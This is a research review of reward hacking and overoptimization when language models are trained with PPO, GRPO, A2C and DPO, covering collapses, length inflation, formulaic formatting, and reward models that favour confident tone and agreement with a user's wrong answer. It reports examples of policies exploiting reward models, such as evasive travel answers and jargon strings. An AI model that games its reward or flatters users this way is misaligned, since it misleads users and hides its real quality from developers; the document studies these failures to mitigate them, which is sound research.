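Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained four base models with PPO, GRPO and A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic), an older algorithm that has a critic like PPO but doesn't clip its updates. The prompts came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Each base model was the starting point for its own reward model. They mainly wanted to test a bounded reward, but their control runs used the reward model's raw scores, so those runs can be used to compare the algorithms.

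The measure of quality was the trained model's win rate against the supervised model it started from. GPT-5-nano compared the two models' answers to 256 test prompts, judging each pair twice, once in each order. Two members of the team also judged 200 pairs from a PPO run. They agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the pairs, almost as often as they agreed with each other (78%).

Each step in the plots is one training prompt. The dataset has about 43,000 prompts, so a run on a tenth of it lasts about 4,300 steps.

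| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Win rate declines after about 10,000 steps | Win rate declines from 15,000, collapse from 17,000 | Stable, with a mild late divergence |
| Gemma2-9B | Overoptimization from 1,500, collapse from 2,600, final win rate of zero | No gain in win rate as the proxy reward rises, collapse from 3,400, final win rate of zero | Mild decline from 3,400 to 4,200 |
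| Llama3.1-8B | Overoptimization from 1,600, then collapse from about 2,600 | Stable | Win rate falls from 0.68 to 0.52 between 1,700 and 4,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradual improvement | Stable, with little improvement | Steady improvement to 0.84 |

The Llama run is the clearest case of overoptimization under GRPO. Its proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell by 16 percentage points. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement over the starting model, so the policy had lost nearly all of its gain. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 points, so the fall on Llama is too large to be chance. The mild divergences on the two Gemma models could partly be noise.

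### Overoptimization and critic failure

The worst PPO and A2C runs failed in two phases. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 between steps 15,000 and 17,000 while the win rate declined, which is ordinary overoptimization. Over the next 4,000 steps, the proxy reward fell to about 1.7 and the win rate dropped to 0.40. Exploitation alone cannot explain this second phase, because a policy that exploits a reward model gets high scores from it.

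Fu and colleagues attribute the collapses to the critic, which learns to predict reward by minimizing its squared error. Large, variable rewards are harder to predict, and the critic's errors directly affect the advantages. If the critic overestimates the reward on one prompt by 3 points and underestimates it on another by 3, PPO discourages average answers to the first prompt and reinforces average answers to the second. GRPO avoids this problem because it calculates its baseline from the group's actual scores.

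The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. None of the four GRPO runs collapsed, and bounding the reward helped PPO and A2C more than it helped GRPO. But A2C also has a critic, and it stayed stable on Llama. The two phases may also be connected, since exploitation raises scores into a range the critic has rarely had to predict.

Only the first phase should count when comparing how fast each algorithm exploits the reward model. PPO's win rate began to decline at about step 1,500 on Gemma2-9B and 1,600 on Llama, while GRPO's began to decline at about 3,400 and 1,700. By this measure, GRPO was slower on Gemma2-9B and about equal on Llama.

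Examples of what the policies wrote during the first phase are available only for PPO, so it's unclear whether GRPO finds the same exploits. Asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, a Gemma2-2B policy trained with PPO described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never made the comparison. Another, trained on a different dataset, answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a nearly meaningless string of technical terms.

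### Learning rates and run lengths

Fu and colleagues chose a learning rate and run length for each combination of base model and algorithm. The table gives the policy's learning rate, followed by the share of the dataset used.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 6 × 10⁻⁷, 50% | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 20% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10% |
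| Llama3.1-8B | 2 × 10⁻⁷, 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁷, 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 10% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2 × 10⁻⁷, 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁷, 10% | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 10% |

These settings affect how to interpret some of the results. On Gemma2-2B, the GRPO run ended after about 8,600 prompts, while PPO's win rate began to fall only after 10,000, so GRPO may look stable there only because its run ended before a decline began. On Llama, GRPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's and twenty times A2C's, yet GRPO and PPO began to decline at almost the same step. A2C, with the lowest rate, didn't decline at all.

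Gemma2-9B is the fairest comparison because PPO and GRPO used the same learning rate and number of prompts. GRPO's decline began about 1,900 prompts later than PPO's and stayed mild. This is one pair of runs, but it's the best direct evidence available comparing PPO and GRPO with a learned reward, and it favors GRPO.

Even that pair differed in other ways. GRPO sampled five answers per prompt and PPO one, so GRPO had trained on about 17,000 answers when its decline began and PPO on about 1,500. The nominal KL coefficient was 0.005 for both, but the two algorithms applied the penalty differently, so it didn't restrain them equally. Penalty strength mattered for PPO in a separate experiment on Gemma2-2B, where raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A different coefficient could therefore have changed which algorithm declined first.

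The base model seems to have mattered more than the algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't overoptimize under any of the three algorithms, even though its GRPO run had the highest learning rate of all. Fu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive. Each reward model started from the same base model as its policy, so the Qwen policy may also have faced a reward model with fewer exploitable errors.

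### Methods that train on fixed preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Fu and colleagues trained DPO and GRPO with the same learning rates and run lengths. On Llama, DPO reached a win rate of about 0.74, while GRPO's win rate began to decline from 0.68. DPO also finished ahead on Gemma2-9B. GRPO finished slightly ahead on Gemma2-2B and clearly ahead on Qwen, 0.84 to about 0.77.

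Ono and colleagues similarly compared DPO and Dr. GRPO in their summarization experiments. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, and measured how often a gold model preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

| Method | Best win rate during training | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | – | 15.7% |
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.8% | 21.0% |

Dr. GRPO reached a higher peak than DPO but then lost almost all of that performance. DPO's small decline shows that it can overoptimize too, but it never samples new answers, so it cannot discover and reinforce a high-scoring trick. In this comparison, Dr. GRPO is the better choice if the developer can detect the peak; otherwise, DPO is much better.

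### The REINFORCE++ chat comparison

Hu and colleagues make the main published case that GRPO is unusually prone to exploiting its reward model. In their chat experiment, GRPO's proxy reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, which they interpreted as reward hacking. All the policies started from the same supervised Llama-3-8B model and trained on 20,000 prompts with the same reward model. The experiment included GRPO, REINFORCE++, RLOO and ReMax, which subtracts the score of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

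| Method | Answers per prompt | Scale of the advantages | Arena-Hard score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Divided by the batch's standard deviation | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Divided by the group spread σ | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | Not divided | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 2 | Not divided | 45.1 | 805 |

GRPO and REINFORCE++ finished with nearly the same score, which counts against that interpretation. Hu and colleagues point to the score per token, which is 0.0561 for REINFORCE++ and 0.0544 for GRPO. That ratio isn't a good measure of quality, because a policy that scored only 30 with answers half as long as those from REINFORCE++ would easily have the highest score per token in the table.

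The answer lengths don't support the explanation either. Hu and colleagues link the hacking to normalization within the group and note that hacking often takes the form of longer answers. But RLOO, which doesn't divide by σ, produced the longest answers, and ReMax, which also doesn't, produced the shortest. The number of answers per prompt fits the pattern better, since the two methods that sampled four per prompt produced the longest answers. With only four runs and differences of at most 8%, that match could easily be a coincidence.

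Sampling more answers could also explain GRPO's faster start. GRPO sampled four answers per prompt and compared them with each other, which controlled for the prompt's difficulty, while REINFORCE++ sampled one answer per prompt and took its baseline from the whole batch. A method that learns faster from the same prompts will raise the proxy reward faster whether or not it exploits the reward model's errors. The difference in KL penalties may also have contributed.

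However, equal final scores don't rule out that GRPO exploits the reward model faster, because quality can pass through the same value while rising and while falling. In Ono and colleagues' run, a policy with a 21% win rate could be early in training or far past its peak. GRPO may similarly have peaked above 46.8 and declined by the end, while REINFORCE++ was still improving. Scores from intermediate checkpoints would show whether this happened.

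The same paper reports a more striking result in mathematics. After training on only 30 competition questions, the GRPO policy solved 95% of them but none of the following year's questions, while the REINFORCE++ policy solved 71% and 2.5% respectively. A program checked the answers, so there was no reward model to exploit. The GRPO policy had overfitted the training questions, which is a reason for caution about small prompt sets rather than about learned rewards.

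### Changing only the division by σ

Experiments that compare runs with and without the division avoid most of these confounds. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* includes three such pairs of runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with eight answers per prompt. The first pair, mentioned earlier, trained on the reward model's score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the rest of its group, in either wording or meaning.

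| Reward | AlpacaEval with division | AlpacaEval without | Creative writing with division | Creative writing without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Score × difference in wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Score × difference in meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division improved five of the six results. The creative writing scores have margins of error of about 3 to 4 points, so no single pair is decisive, but AlpacaEval scores rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points in every pair. Removing the division did little to preserve variety in the first pair. The starting model averaged 5.28 distinct answers per prompt in a test of novelty. After training on the reward model's score, this fell to 2.08 with the division and 2.28 without it.

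Final scores don't distinguish exploitation from less efficient learning, so the image-generator experiments in *GARDO* remain the more direct evidence. Removing the division in those experiments improved scores on measures outside the training reward, while largely preserving learning speed and the high proxy reward. The division therefore seems to have lowered quality for a given amount of proxy reward.

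Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO and found a large difference in speed but hardly any in outcome. The reward was the sum of two automatic checks, one for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. Neither check was a learned model, but the length check was easy to satisfy without solving the problem, much like a stylistic preference in a reward model.

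GRPO and Dr. GRPO both taught the policies to guess. When trained only on correctness, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 48% of the test problems within four attempts. With the length check added, it solved 14% under GRPO, with answers averaging 9 tokens, and 17% under Dr. GRPO, with answers averaging 29 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the length check solved 22% under GRPO and 21% under Dr. GRPO, with answers averaging 9 tokens in both cases.

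The difference in speed appeared in a simulation with three possible actions. One earned nothing, and the other two satisfied only the easy check or only the hard check. The easy action started with a 42% share and the hard one with 28%. At the same step size, the easy action's share reached 90% after a median of 2,433 iterations under GRPO and 7,258 under Dr. GRPO.

That threefold difference arises mostly because GRPO's average update in this simulation is larger than Dr. GRPO's, though both point in the same direction. For groups of eight, the ratio is about 2.1 when half of the answers earn a reward and approaches √7 ÷ (7/8), or 3.0, when nearly all of them do. Tripling Dr. GRPO's learning rate would remove most of the gap. GRPO would also learn a useful behavior about three times as fast, so the simulation doesn't show that it speeds up exploits in particular. In real training, AdamW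 would cancel much of a uniform difference in scale, which may be why the language models ended up so alike.

Ono and colleagues' Dr. GRPO runs left out the division and still overoptimized, and tuning other settings didn't prevent this. The best of six KL coefficients between 0 and 0.2 gave a final win rate of 21.0%. Changing the number of answers per prompt hardly helped either, with final win rates of 26.2% for groups of 4 and 23.2% for groups of 16. Ono and colleagues didn't run standard GRPO, so it's unknown whether the division would have made the win rate fall faster, slower or further.

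The models and the task made a large difference, as in Fu and colleagues' runs. When the policy and the reward model both started from Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO raised the win rate on summarization from 35.6% to 89.9%, but the win rate on general instructions fell from 47.9% to 42.3%. A difference between two algorithms on one model and task may therefore not hold for another.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

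A clean test would start every run from the same policy and use the same reward model, prompts and number of answers per prompt, which is possible because PPO can also sample several. The averaging over tokens, the clipping and the reuse of old batches should match too. Four versions would separate the main causes: scores with only the group mean subtracted, those scores divided by the group's standard deviation, those scores divided by the batch's standard deviation, and PPO with its critic.

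The first set of runs should have no KL penalty, because the same coefficient has a different effect when σ or the placement of the penalty changes. A second set could add the penalty in one fixed place, with coefficients chosen so that the runs reach similar KL divergences.

Because the division changes the size of the updates, each version should be run at several learning rates rather than one shared rate. The test should compare gold scores at equal proxy reward as well as at equal numbers of steps. Versions with the same gold score at every level of proxy reward differ only in speed, while a version with a lower gold score at the same proxy reward gets more of that reward from the reward model's errors. Every run should continue past its peak gold score, and the PPO runs should record the critic's prediction error so that a critic failure isn't mistaken for exploitation.

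A comparison also needs several random seeds. Across Ono and colleagues' three seeds, the standard deviation of Dr. GRPO's win rate was 2.0 points for the peak and 5.4 points for the final value, so the final win rates of two single runs could differ by several points by chance.

Such a test is feasible at small scale. Ono and colleagues' Pythia 1B runs took about 7.5 seconds per step on eight GPUs, or a little over four hours for 2,000 steps. Testing four versions, each with three learning rates and three seeds, would take 36 runs, or less than a week on the same hardware, plus some extra time for PPO's critic.

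## Why do chat models trained with GRPO write longer and more formulaic answers?

Answers can grow longer during GRPO training for two reasons. The reward model may have a length bias, scoring longer answers higher regardless of quality. GRPO's loss also divides each answer's update by its length, which weakens the penalty on long, low-scoring answers. The published chat runs suggest that the reward model is the main cause.

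### Length bias in reward models

Researchers noticed the problem before GRPO existed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that answers grew longer during training on human feedback and that much of the measured improvement came from optimizing for length. People often have trouble judging complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher.

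Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the pattern, and some reward models now err in the other direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K questions. For each question, they had a Llama model write a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

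They also tested chat prompts, with 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins when concise | Correct answer wins when padded | Score–length correlation on chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 |
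| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 |

On mathematics problems, DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than guessing when the answers were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was padded. On chat prompts, however, three of those four, including Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers.

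GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt is the one that matters. Across the five reward models, the size of the correlation averaged 0.10 within prompts and 0.32 when the answers to all prompts were pooled. A correction by Huang and colleagues cut the pooled figure to 0.04 but did not reduce the within-prompt figure, which was 0.12 afterward. A developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have thought the bias was gone.

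GRPO rescales each group's scores to a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of 0.134 between length and score, an answer whose length is one standard deviation above its group's average therefore gets an extra advantage of about 0.13. That is small next to a typical advantage of 1, but on average it favors longer answers across prompts. Some of it may be deserved, since the correlation doesn't show whether the longer answers were better.

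Fein and colleagues reduced length bias without retraining the reward models. They took the difference between a model's average internal representations of long and short answers, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. The average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When they used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers to each GSM8K question, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias had little effect on accuracy at that level of optimization, although a GRPO run can exploit it much more.

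### Dividing the loss by answer length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers in the group. Each token in an answer of L tokens is therefore weighted by A/L, where A is the answer's advantage. Liu and colleagues identified this division by L as one reason answers grow longer.

Suppose two bad answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens while the other has 800. The push on each token is −0.005 in the short answer and −0.00125 in the long one. Both answers get the same total penalty, but the long one spreads it over four times as many tokens. For two good answers of these lengths with an advantage of 1, the pushes are +0.005 and +0.00125, so GRPO reinforces each token of the short one more strongly. Liu and colleagues therefore expect correct answers to become shorter and incorrect ones longer.

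These two effects can cancel out in the average length. If a group contains one good and one bad answer of each length, the pushes are +0.005 and −0.005 on the short answers and +0.00125 and −0.00125 on the long ones, so neither length gains overall. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because good and bad answers contribute about equally to the gradient. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, the variant that computes the ratio ρ over whole answers.

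The effect is modest in measurements on mathematics. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to GSM8K questions from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212. The test covered only 100 questions, so there can't have been many wrong answers. Wrong answers were already a third longer than correct ones before GRPO began, presumably because hard questions take more work and produce more mistakes. Question difficulty may also explain part of the gap in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), where a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer answers when it was wrong.

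With a learned reward, a "bad" answer is one that scores below its group's average. Nearly every group has some of these, even if all its answers are useful, so dividing the loss by answer length can favour long answers even in a group of good ones.

Dr. GRPO removes the division by each answer's own length, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Both give every token in the group the same weight, so the 800-token bad answer gets four times the total penalty of the 200-token one.

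These fixes have drawbacks. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's gradients vary more from batch to batch. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that equal weight per token makes the balance between good and bad answers depend on their lengths. If a group has equal numbers of good and bad answers, and the good ones average 200 tokens while the bad ones average 800, the bad answers get four times as much total weight in the update.

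Switching to PPO may not avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by answer length, even though PPO's objective contains no such division. Comparing the two algorithms on length therefore requires checking the code as well as the formulas.

The KL penalty is another possible source of difference. PPO applies it at every token, so the total grows with length. If an answer diverges from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 points for 200 tokens and 0.8 points for 800. The longer answer comes out ahead only if its reward is more than 0.6 points higher. GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, so a longer answer with the same divergence per token gets the same penalty.

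### Chat runs in which answers doubled in length

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measurements. Li and colleagues trained the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with standard GRPO, using prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a reference answer's score from each answer's score and passed the result through a sigmoid to keep the reward between 0 and 1. They trained for 400 steps with groups of eight answers and a β of 0.001.

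| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard length in tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1% | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9% | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |

Answers grew longer throughout training and roughly doubled in length on Arena-Hard. Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score rose by 19.2 points, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 6.2 points.

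Li and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval, but took the Arena-Hard scores from the judge's comparisons without correcting for length. A judge that favours long answers would therefore raise the Arena-Hard score much more than the AlpacaEval win rate.

This probably explains most of the disagreement, but the benchmarks also use different prompts. An answer of nearly 2,000 tokens may be reasonable for a difficult technical request but excessive for a simple one. The length correction is also an estimate, and it extrapolates a long way when a policy's answers have become 2.7 times as long. The 4B run counts as overoptimized by the length-controlled win rate but not by Arena-Hard.

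Qwen3-8B improved on both benchmarks, so some of its gain was probably real. The gain doesn't seem to have required the extra length, because Li and colleagues' own method, which rescales rewards by length, reached 92.8 on Arena-Hard with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

Dividing by answer length is unlikely to have doubled the length of the answers. Li and colleagues' printed objective sums the token terms without dividing by length, so if their code matched it, the division can't have been the cause. The reward model is a more likely cause, because its scores correlated with length on chat prompts (+0.134).

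But the same reward model shortened answers in a different run. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, used it to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat, and the average answer shrank from 1,064 to 845 tokens. Fewer than a quarter of the training prompts were chat. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that Skywork-Llama-8B penalizes padded mathematics answers, although the runs also differed in other settings. A reward model's effect on length evidently depends on both the prompts and the model, so a developer can't predict it from one overall measure of length bias.

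### Longer answers under a language-model judge

Feng and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 to grade each answer and used its grades as the reward. Average answer length rose by 33% for a Llama policy, from 153 to 203 tokens, and by 37% for Qwen3-8B, from 1,064 to 1,462.

The RLAR paper describes these outputs as 30% longer than those of policies trained partly on rules. Its results table shows a larger gap. Training with the GPT-5 judge produced answers 43% longer for Llama and 48% longer for Qwen than training with RLAR, the paper's own system, which chooses a reward model or a checking program for each prompt.

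Not all of the extra text was padding. After training with GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 32% to 92% and Llama's from 61% to 72%. But Llama's accuracy on the harder MATH problems fell from 50% to 43%. Chat scores rose for both models, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-5 graded the chat answers in both training and evaluation.

### One format for every question

The same experiments also produced formulaic answers. The GSM8K instructions required four hash marks before the final answer, while the MATH instructions required the answer in a box. When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on any of three reward models that give a single score, the policy's GSM8K result fell from 32% to zero. They read the outputs and found that the policies were putting every answer in a box.

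The policies could still do mathematics, and their accuracy on MATH rose from 20% to between 36% and 73%, depending on the reward model. But they had learned one format and used it everywhere, and the reward models evidently gave the instruction too little weight to prevent this. Once every answer in a group ignores the instruction, any penalty for ignoring it cancels out. The policy trained with the GPT-5 judge kept the two formats separate.

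### Tone, flattery and familiar phrasing

Reward models are also biased against hedging, which could make answers sound alike. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers stated directly. The hedge lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A policy can therefore earn a higher reward by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

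Agreeing with the user can also raise the score. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had judged correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. Skywork-Qwen-8B then favoured the wrong answer least often, 24% of the time, and DeBERTa most often, 63% of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured it 31% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer particular writing styles. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable a text was under that model than under the others, then correlated this measure with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This could partly reflect quality, if good answers tend to use Qwen's phrasing. But it also suggests that a policy could raise its score by imitating the phrasing of an existing chatbot.

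If headings earn a bonus, the bonus cancels out once every answer in a group has them. But answers in a group nearly always differ in length, so a length bias can keep making them longer until they reach the token limit, which was 4,096 in Li and colleagues' chat runs.

These are biases in reward models, and they don't show how much a trained policy changes. GRPO policies have learned to begin answers with "Okay" and to write stories about galaxies, but nobody appears to have published counts of lists, headings or flattering remarks at successive steps of a GRPO chat run. Wang and colleagues list repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases as common kinds of padding, but they don't measure them under GRPO.

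*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* comes closest to measuring how formulaic answers become. It reports a drop in distinct answers per prompt, which shows that answers to the same prompt grew more alike but not which phrases or layouts they share.

### Collapse to very short answers

GRPO can also make answers much too short. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow the evidence in a prompt even when the user claimed authority and asserted the opposite. In an early run, the policy learned to write brief, noncommittal answers. The average answer fell below 60 tokens by step 400, and the KL divergence spiked to 0.74.

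Their reward came from a classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, not from a preference model. One term in the reward was 1 minus the probability that the answer contradicted a reference answer. A vague sentence contradicts almost nothing, so it scores well on that term without being useful.

Mohsin and colleagues attribute the collapse to the spread of scores within a group, σ. Short hedges all receive similar scores, so in their account σ approaches zero and the advantages vanish. This could explain why the policy kept producing short hedges, but not why it started, since GRPO gives no bonus for tied scores. Advantages also don't vanish when scores are nearly tied, because GRPO divides by σ. It seems more likely that the collapse started because answers get credit for contradicting nothing.

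To prevent the collapse, they first fine-tuned the model on answers grounded in the evidence, raised β to 0.2 and gave zero reward to any answer shorter than 60 words. After these changes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged about 271 tokens per answer.

A learned reward model can also make answers shorter. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, training a Llama policy with Seed-X, a reward model developed for translation, shortened its average answer from 153 to 90 tokens. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.5% to 1.2%, and its chat score from 69.0 to 58.7. The same reward model made Qwen3-8B's answers slightly longer.

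### When longer answers are better

Longer answers can include steps that shorter ones leave out, useful examples or checks on the reasoning, but better performance doesn't always require more text. Li and colleagues also ran plain GRPO on mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and rewards based on correct answers. On AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1% while the average answer shrank from about 13,200 to 11,100 tokens. On an easier set of 500 MATH problems, answers became 25% longer but accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

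Instructions for practical tasks are harder to assess. *How2Everything* (2026) used GRPO to train models to write step-by-step procedures. The reward combined a pass-or-fail score for the procedure with a check on its format and a check that its length was close to a reference procedure's.

| Policy | Length reward | Average tokens | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 98 | 43.5 |
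| Qwen3-4B | No | 130 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 97 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 149 | 67.0 |

*How2Everything* treats the longer answers as "verbosity hacking" and keeps the length reward even though scores are lower with it. That may be too harsh, because an extra 50 tokens is enough for a missing step or a safety warning that a reader might want. But the higher scores without the length reward don't show that the longer answers are better. The benchmark uses the same scoring method as the reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit the scorer would also do well on the benchmark.

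Fein and colleagues offer a useful criterion for mathematics: padding that leaves correctness unchanged should not affect whether a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Open-ended answers have no equivalent of correctness to hold fixed, because adding text can change how complete or clear they are. Researchers could shorten a trained policy's answers and ask people who know the subject whether anything useful is missing. They would have to test several kinds of prompt, since a policy may add needed detail to answers for one kind and padding to answers for another.

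## Can length be controlled within the group without losing quality?

A developer who wants shorter answers from GRPO can change the scores before the algorithm compares them. The simplest change adds a length term, so that an answer with score r trains on r + λs, where s falls as the answer gets longer and λ sets the strength. Group normalization then gives

A = [ (r − mean r) + λ(s − mean s) ] / (standard deviation of r + λs in the group)

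This is the first of two propositions from Li and colleagues, whose plain GRPO chat runs roughly doubled the length of answers. Length always enters the numerator of the advantage with weight λ, but the denominator shrinks when the answers score about the same. For example, if the length term λs has a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group and is uncorrelated with the scores, it contributes about 0.1 to a typical advantage when the scores have a standard deviation of 1. When the scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, it contributes 0.995, so length determines nearly all of the advantage.

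That can be useful if λ matches the reward model's length bias. In the earlier example, four equally good answers of 300 to 330 words scored 3.00 to 3.03 because the reward model added 0.001 points per word. Subtracting 0.001 per word makes the scores equal and the advantages zero. But subtracting 0.002 per word gives 2.40, 2.39, 2.38 and 2.37, so the shortest answer gets the advantage of 1.34 that the longest had before. In a near-tie group, twice the correct penalty does as much harm as no penalty, but it favors short answers instead of long ones.

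Li and colleagues found that at every λ they tried, answers shortened quickly and task reward fell. They blame the separate length term, which lets a policy gain reward by writing less, regardless of quality.

### Multiplying the score instead

Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, divides each score by an amount that depends on length:

new reward = R / (1 + α · length / group's mean length)

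With α = 0.3, an answer of average length keeps 77% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 62.5%. The second proposition shows that the numerator now multiplies an answer's length deviation from the group by the answer's own reward, so a bad answer gains little from being short.

In this example, a weak and a strong group each have four answers of 100, 500, 600 and 800 tokens. Scores rise by 0.05 from each answer to the next, from 0.05 to 0.20 in the weak group and from 0.80 to 0.95 in the strong group. The additive length penalty subtracts 0.3 × length / mean length from each score, and the multiplicative version uses α = 0.3.

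| Tokens | Score in weak / strong group | Advantage without length control | Additive, either group | Multiplicative, weak group | Multiplicative, strong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 / 0.80 | −1.34 | 1.65 | −1.36 | 1.71 |
| 500 | 0.10 / 0.85 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.46 | −0.54 |
| 600 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| 800 | 0.20 / 0.95 | 1.34 | −1.05 | 1.28 | −0.81 |

In both groups, the additive penalty most strongly reinforces the shortest answer, which is also the worst. Multiplicative rescaling avoids this in the weak group but not in the strong one. Li and colleagues want length to matter more once answers are good, but it can then override large differences between answers. Their chat rewards are a sigmoid of an answer's lead over a reference answer, so rewards of 0.80 and 0.95 are 1.56 raw points apart. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a judge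 would prefer the 800-token answer to the 100-token one 83% of the time.

The protection of weak answers also disappears when they tie. If all four answers scored 0.1, the shortest would get an advantage of 1.63, the same as if all four scored 0.9, because dividing by σ cancels the common factor.

The method needs rewards that are never negative, and the analysis behind the propositions assumes a range from 0 to 1. With negative scores, the method favours longer answers. At α = 0.3, a score of −2 becomes −1.74 for an answer half the average length and −1.38 for one 1.5 times the average. Adding a constant to every score would also change how strongly length counts, although it would not change the preferences of a Bradley–Terry model. The reference answer and the sigmoid set the zero point.

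### How strong should the penalty be?

Li and colleagues choose α by imagining an answer that has the group's highest reward and its average length. That answer should keep a non-negative advantage:

highest reward / (1 + α) ≥ mean rescaled reward of the group

Early in training, they test several values of α and keep the largest one that meets this condition in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%. They don't try to protect every top-scoring answer, because when most of a group ties for the top, the longer of the tied answers must fall below the mean, however small α is. They discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward.

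The strong group in the table passes this test, since 0.95 / 1.3 is 0.73, which is above the mean rescaled reward of 0.68. Its actual best answer still gets −0.81 because it is longer than average. If the answers a reward model scores highest tend to be long, groups can pass the test while training discourages most of those answers.

The published comparison of α values comes from mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and automatic checks.

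| α | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 0.33 (chosen) | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
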